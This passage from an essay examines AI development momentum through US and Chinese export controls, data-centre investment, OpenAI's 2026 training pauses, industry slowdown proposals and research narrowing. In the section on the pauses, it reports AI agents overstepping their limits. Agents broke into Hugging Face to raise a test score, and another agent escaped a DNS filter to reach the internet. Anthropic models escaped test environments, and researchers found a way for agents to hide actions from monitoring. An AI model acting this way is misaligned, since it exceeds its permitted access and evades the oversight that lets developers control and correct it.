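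The computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, so if only computing power mattered, a country with a fifth as much would be a year behind. Likewise, a lag of four months would mean the leader had 1.7 times as much computing power (5 to the power of 4/12), and a lag of ten months would mean it had 3.8 times as much. Chinese developers have therefore made up for much of their disadvantage, whether by using chips better, learning from published methods and American models' answers, or renting and smuggling hardware.

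The opposite reading is that the controls created a reverse salient and gave Chinese system builders a reason to repair it. DeepSeek is the clearest case. Its H800s calculated as fast as H100s but exchanged data less than half as fast, so they risked spending much of their time waiting. DeepSeek's engineers turned this into a critical problem, how to move data without interrupting the calculation, and solved it in several ways:

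1. They reserved 20 of the 132 processors on each chip for moving data and timed the transfers to overlap with calculations.
2. They had V3 send each token to no more than four computers.
3. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the data to move.
4. They used only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for each token.

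The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting staff and earlier experiments. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came out in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first.

This was a real repair, but it doesn't show that the controls were useless. DeepSeek had bought the H800s while they were legal. It also published its methods, which a rival with more chips could use to train a larger model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues that R1 was little used for valuable work, while the newer Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 do real programming work.

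Huawei's position in its home market is the stronger evidence for this reading. By keeping Nvidia out, the American rules gave Huawei a large territory without its most dangerous competitor, much as Insull's exclusive contract with General Electric had done for him. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and its customers have to adapt their software to its designs. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side while China tried to replace American technology.

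The two readings are compatible, because the shortage comes first and the stronger competitor later. Which matters more depends on when AI takes off. If AI starts speeding up AI research within the next two or three years, a developer with five times the chips could run five times as many AI researchers, and a temporary shortage in China might decide who leads. If takeoff is ten or twenty years away, the controls may mainly have helped create a second chip industry outside American control. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so the past four years can't settle the question. The reversals probably made the trade-off worse for Washington, since Chinese companies kept receiving some chips while learning that they couldn't rely on the supply.

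### What makes a control point last

A ban on exports causes no shortage while the buyer can use existing stock, and it stops causing one when the buyer has a replacement:

length of shortage = time to build a replacement − time that stocks and smuggling cover

If stocks last two years, the shortage lasts four years when a replacement takes six years to develop, and one year when it takes three. Advance warning shortens the shortage because buyers can build up larger stocks and start work on a replacement sooner. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, four months before the American export rule on memory.

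Four conditions therefore make a control point last. The product should have few suppliers, because each one has to comply. If each supplier has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 86 per cent with three suppliers but only 36 per cent with twenty. The product should also have no good substitute, and a replacement should take a long time to build. Finally, it should be visible enough for officials to notice when somebody moves it.

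| Control point | Suppliers | Substitute | Time to replace | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | One | Older machines, at higher cost | Many years | Very high |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly three | Slower memory | Several years | Low |
| Training data | Many | Other data, or text from models | A year at most | Very low |
| Closed model weights | A few | Open models | Months | Very low |
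| Cloud access | Many | Other clouds, or chips in China | Days to months | High only to the provider |

Lithography comes closest to meeting all four. ASML's most advanced machines weigh around 180 tonnes, travel in dozens of containers and need the company's engineers to keep them running, so smuggling one is impractical. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even this control point may therefore last only about a decade from the first restrictions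 in 2019.

Memory also has few suppliers, and Huawei's shortage of chips suggests that restricting memory exports has an effect. But memory is small enough to smuggle, companies stocked up before the restrictions began, and Huawei has started to make its own. Training data meets none of the criteria, as the size of China's own data industry shows.

Each developer is the only legal supplier of its own model weights, but a single theft would end its control over them because the thief could make unlimited copies. An export licence adds little to the developer's own security, and it stops mattering within months if a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model.

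Cloud access has many suppliers and is easy to replace, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to train models at home and rent computing abroad only to answer users. The weak point of cloud controls is that a provider has to find out who ultimately owns a customer, and the customer may have good reason to hide it.

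### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 technologies in the draft are AI technologies, including ways to design AI chips from stacked dies. The government would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains the limits for models. A company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

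- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The United States used the first number in its abandoned control on model weights. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the second. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so of the three, only ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu keeps private, would face a real restriction. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces.

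The draft is partly a response to Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up developed before moving to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The new controls would let officials stop such transfers before a company leaves.

China's AI companies have so far lost little. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, but state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax could carry on business as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Judged by the four conditions, the draft would give China little power over American AI, because American developers have better models of their own.

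China has a much stronger control point in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and some chip-making equipment. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and new refineries elsewhere take years to build. China announced broad limits on rare-earth exports in October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. The two governments suspended these measures in a truce that November. The American suspension runs until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

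## Investment, momentum and the pauses of 2026

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, but neither the US nor China has used them to halt AI development as a whole. If frontier AI has momentum in Hughes's sense, even the companies that build it should find it hard to stop, because so much capital, skill and political interest depends on further growth. OpenAI provided a rare test of this in 2026, when it twice halted some of its most important training.

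### The money already committed

Early in 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together that is at least $490 billion, nearly sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate of what the Abilene campus has cost, though some of the money is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

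Technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly out of profits, but some now borrow heavily. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged to finance a $27 billion campus in Louisiana through a joint venture that the investment firm Blue Owl mostly owns. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, soon after OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it over roughly five years. OpenAI was making large losses at the time, so Oracle's lenders were also taking a risk on OpenAI.

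Contracts for electricity can last much longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner plans to reopen it.

The build-out also affects the wider economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of the growth in output. The 92 per cent figure overstates the economy's dependence on AI, because not all of the equipment was for AI and much of it came from abroad. Even so, a government that wants growth has a reason to leave the industry alone. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and gave the American lead over China as his reason (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents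 probed US government sites*, 2026).

These commitments resemble the ones that kept BASF looking for new uses for its high-pressure plants, but AI hardware ages faster. Developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its release, whereas a power station can run for decades. AI companies therefore have to replace much of their equipment every few years, and each replacement gives lenders and managers a chance to stop investing.

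### A boom that could reverse

This spending could instead be a financial boom. Customers' returns have been disappointing so far, and Olson estimates that the use of AI agents would have to grow at least 20-fold to justify companies' spending on data centres. If lenders lost confidence, new building could stop quickly, much as Insull lost control of his companies in about six months.

Existing data centres would probably keep running, as Insull's power stations did. On the Abilene figures, electricity adds only about a tenth to the cost of the chips. A buyer who got the chips cheaply from a bankrupt owner could therefore profit at prices that had ruined the owner, although staff and repairs would add to the running costs. After the telecoms crash of 2001, surviving companies got unused fibre-optic cable in much the same way, for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. Unlike fibre, though,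 chips can't be left idle for years until customers appear.

Momentum therefore looks stronger in operating AI than in expanding it. Companies have good reasons to keep using the chips they own whatever happens to their lenders, but they can keep adding more only while investors expect returns. A crash could even help developers who still had money by making computing power cheap.

### OpenAI's two pauses

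The first pause came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A second reason came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning that it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier developers to adopt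 such a policy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some Astra training continued where it met the new security rules. Other work had to wait until engineers had moved it to more secure computers, and they moved safety research first.

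The second pause began with an agent that was learning to search for information and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. On 20 September it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted staff three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

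OpenAI ended that training run and then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The wider halt, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, lasted between six and eleven days, and training resumed on 1 October.

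| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's possible Critical rating | An agent reached the internet during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What kept running | Astra work that met the new security rules | ChatGPT and the public programming interface |
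| What changed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No internet access; AI agents attack the defences to test them |

OpenAI made both decisions itself and also decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. It continued to launch products in the meantime. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model with a Critical cybersecurity rating four days after announcing the September halt.

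While training was stopped, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not confirmed this.

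Anthropic's response was more limited. In August it said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But after its own models escaped from test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports.

### What a short halt is evidence of

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable training within days, without an order from a government or a court. That rules out the strongest version of momentum, in which nobody inside the system can stop anything. The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long halt because they cost so little. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 was about $19 billion, or $52 million a day. If all of that computing had stood idle for eleven days, the company would have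 wasted about $570 million. In a year-long halt it would have wasted the whole $19 billion and still owed its suppliers.

In Hughes's terms, the pauses look more like the repair of a reverse salient than a change of direction. Containment had fallen behind what the models could do, and this held back training. Engineers restated the danger as specific problems, such as a gap in a filter, and resumed work after solving them. A utility doesn't lose its momentum when it shuts down a turbine for repair. Sovacool and colleagues report Hughes's view that breaking a mature system's momentum takes an upheaval such as a war, but add that social and regulatory movements can also do it when technology is changing.

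The lasting changes are better evidence of redirection. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. If this applied to everything a developer did, the extra computing power would equal about two months of growth at the 2025 rate, when the world's capacity tripled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. These measures make it easier to pause again, which the company expects to need to do, and they also make it safer to continue development.

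### Slowing down together

Many people inside the industry want the option of a longer slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported in July that over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to make one possible. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down. That same week, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research (Kahn reports both in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026)).

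Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Proof that the rival had paused would not help, because continuing would still earn 4 points and pausing only 3.

The result changes if continuing alone is worth only 2 points, perhaps because an accident would hurt everyone. Each developer then prefers to pause once it is sure that the other has. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic describes its own position this way, saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that is sincere, inspection could be enough to make a joint pause work, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties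 for breaking the agreement.

On 12 September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to inspect them, and asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. A company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to delay products can look like an illegal agreement to limit supply. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators. Constantin, who reports the exchange in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

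On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs claim three times their losses, so even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing a slowdown publicly.

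Altman thinks the companies should set common standards without waiting for the government, and says that pacing means going slower than is technically possible, not stopping. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. On 30 November OpenAI was still proposing shared thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards worked. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it described its own pauses as a competitive disadvantage. Yet the proposal itself, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

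Competition from China limits how long an American agreement could last. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind in early December, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for longer than that. The two governments have made only a small start on cooperation. Condon notes that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers.

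### Local bans on data centres

Some towns, like Lordstown in Ohio, have instead tried to stop data centres from being built. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, suspended new data-centre proposals for a year after residents objected to a secretive project. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The $64 billion total is only about 13 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend in 2026.

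Singapore's experience suggests that a moratorium in one place can shift construction to its neighbours. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to relax the policy in 2022. In the meantime, many developers turned to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, which became one of the region's busiest areas for data centre construction. A moratorium also affects only future capacity, so it would take two or three years to reduce the supply of computing power.

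### Would a pause store up a jump?

A common argument against pausing is that chips would keep accumulating, so training runs would jump in size when the pause ended. Suppose that the largest training run uses 100 units of computing power, and that governments forbid anything larger for a year. If the world's capacity keeps tripling every year, a developer can start a run of 300 units on the day the ban ends. Without the ban, training runs would have passed through 150 and 200 units, and people could have studied each model before the next one arrived.

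But the 300-unit run starts no earlier than it would have without the ban, so by AI Impacts' method it is zero years ahead of the old trend. The ban gives people a year in which nobody trains anything larger than 100 units, but they lose the intermediate models. Whether that is a good trade depends on how they use the year.

Chip production would probably slow too, because companies buy chips expecting to sell better models. If capacity only doubled during the ban, developers would resume at 200 units and need more than four months to reach 300. The ban would then cause a real delay and a smaller jump at the end.

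Better algorithms make the problem worse. Training efficiency has been doubling about every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold increase each year. If research continued during the ban, a permitted run of 100 units would do the work of 250 by the end of the year, and the first run of 300 units would do the work of about 750. At that rate, after five years a fixed limit on computing power would allow runs that do about a hundred times as much work as those permitted at the start. A long ban would therefore need a limit that falls over time, or some restriction on research.

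None of this matters much for pauses as short as OpenAI's, because even if the world's capacity triples every year, it grows by only about 4 per cent in two weeks. The argument is strongest for a long halt that begins when AI can already do most AI research, because developers could use the stored chips to run AI researchers as soon as the halt ended. That is also when extra time for safety work would be most valuable. Anyone who argues that developers should hurry now to keep the overhang small has to show that losing the intermediate models would do more harm than the delay would do good, and the size of the stockpile is not enough evidence by itself.

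### Whether the next method will come from outside

Momentum may also influence where a jump comes from. Edison's companies had invested in direct current, and rivals using alternating current solved the problem of transmitting power over long distances. If AI researchers are all working on one approach, the next big improvement might likewise come from people working on another.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, written before ChatGPT existed, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) looked for signs of crowding. They sorted research papers by topic and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the years before their study. Papers involving private companies were less varied than academic ones and had more influence, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning at the expense of other methods and of subjects such as health.

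They attribute the narrowing partly to luck with hardware. The main ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but became practical only in the 2010s, helped by graphics chips developed for video games. Success then attracted investment in more data and better-suited chips, which made other methods look worse. Researchers also have little reason to keep working on an alternative, since most of the benefit would go to others.

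The newest evidence is stronger. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally the papers used different keywords, on a scale where 0 means every keyword is equally common and values near 1 mean a few dominate. The figure was flat until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Researchers changed field 919,000 times, and 54 per cent of those moves were into AI.

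Lu and colleagues also counted ideas. They counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and as a dead one after three years below that level. The number of living ideas rose after each breakthrough and later fell below the ceiling predicted by the growth curve. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the program that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and severe after the transformer. Another fall may have begun since the arrival of large language models, though they say there are too few years of data to be sure. They argue that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field, which leaves fewer different ideas from which to build its successor.

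Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and researchers may just have settled on common terms. The study also doesn't cover the work that frontier developers keep secret, which probably includes many of the most important methods. By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic sped up while published research was narrowing, so a narrow field can still advance quickly with its chosen approach. The findings are more relevant to what happens if that approach stops working.

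Companies that had ignored an outside idea could survive by adopting it later. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, which went on to sell both direct-current and alternating-current equipment. OpenAI likewise built its language models on the transformer, which researchers at Google had developed. The speed of such a change would depend on whether the new method ran well on existing chips. If it did, the largest developers could adopt it within months, and their installed computers would make the jump in capability bigger. If it needed a different kind of chip, its inventors would first have to persuade someone to manufacture that chip in large numbers.
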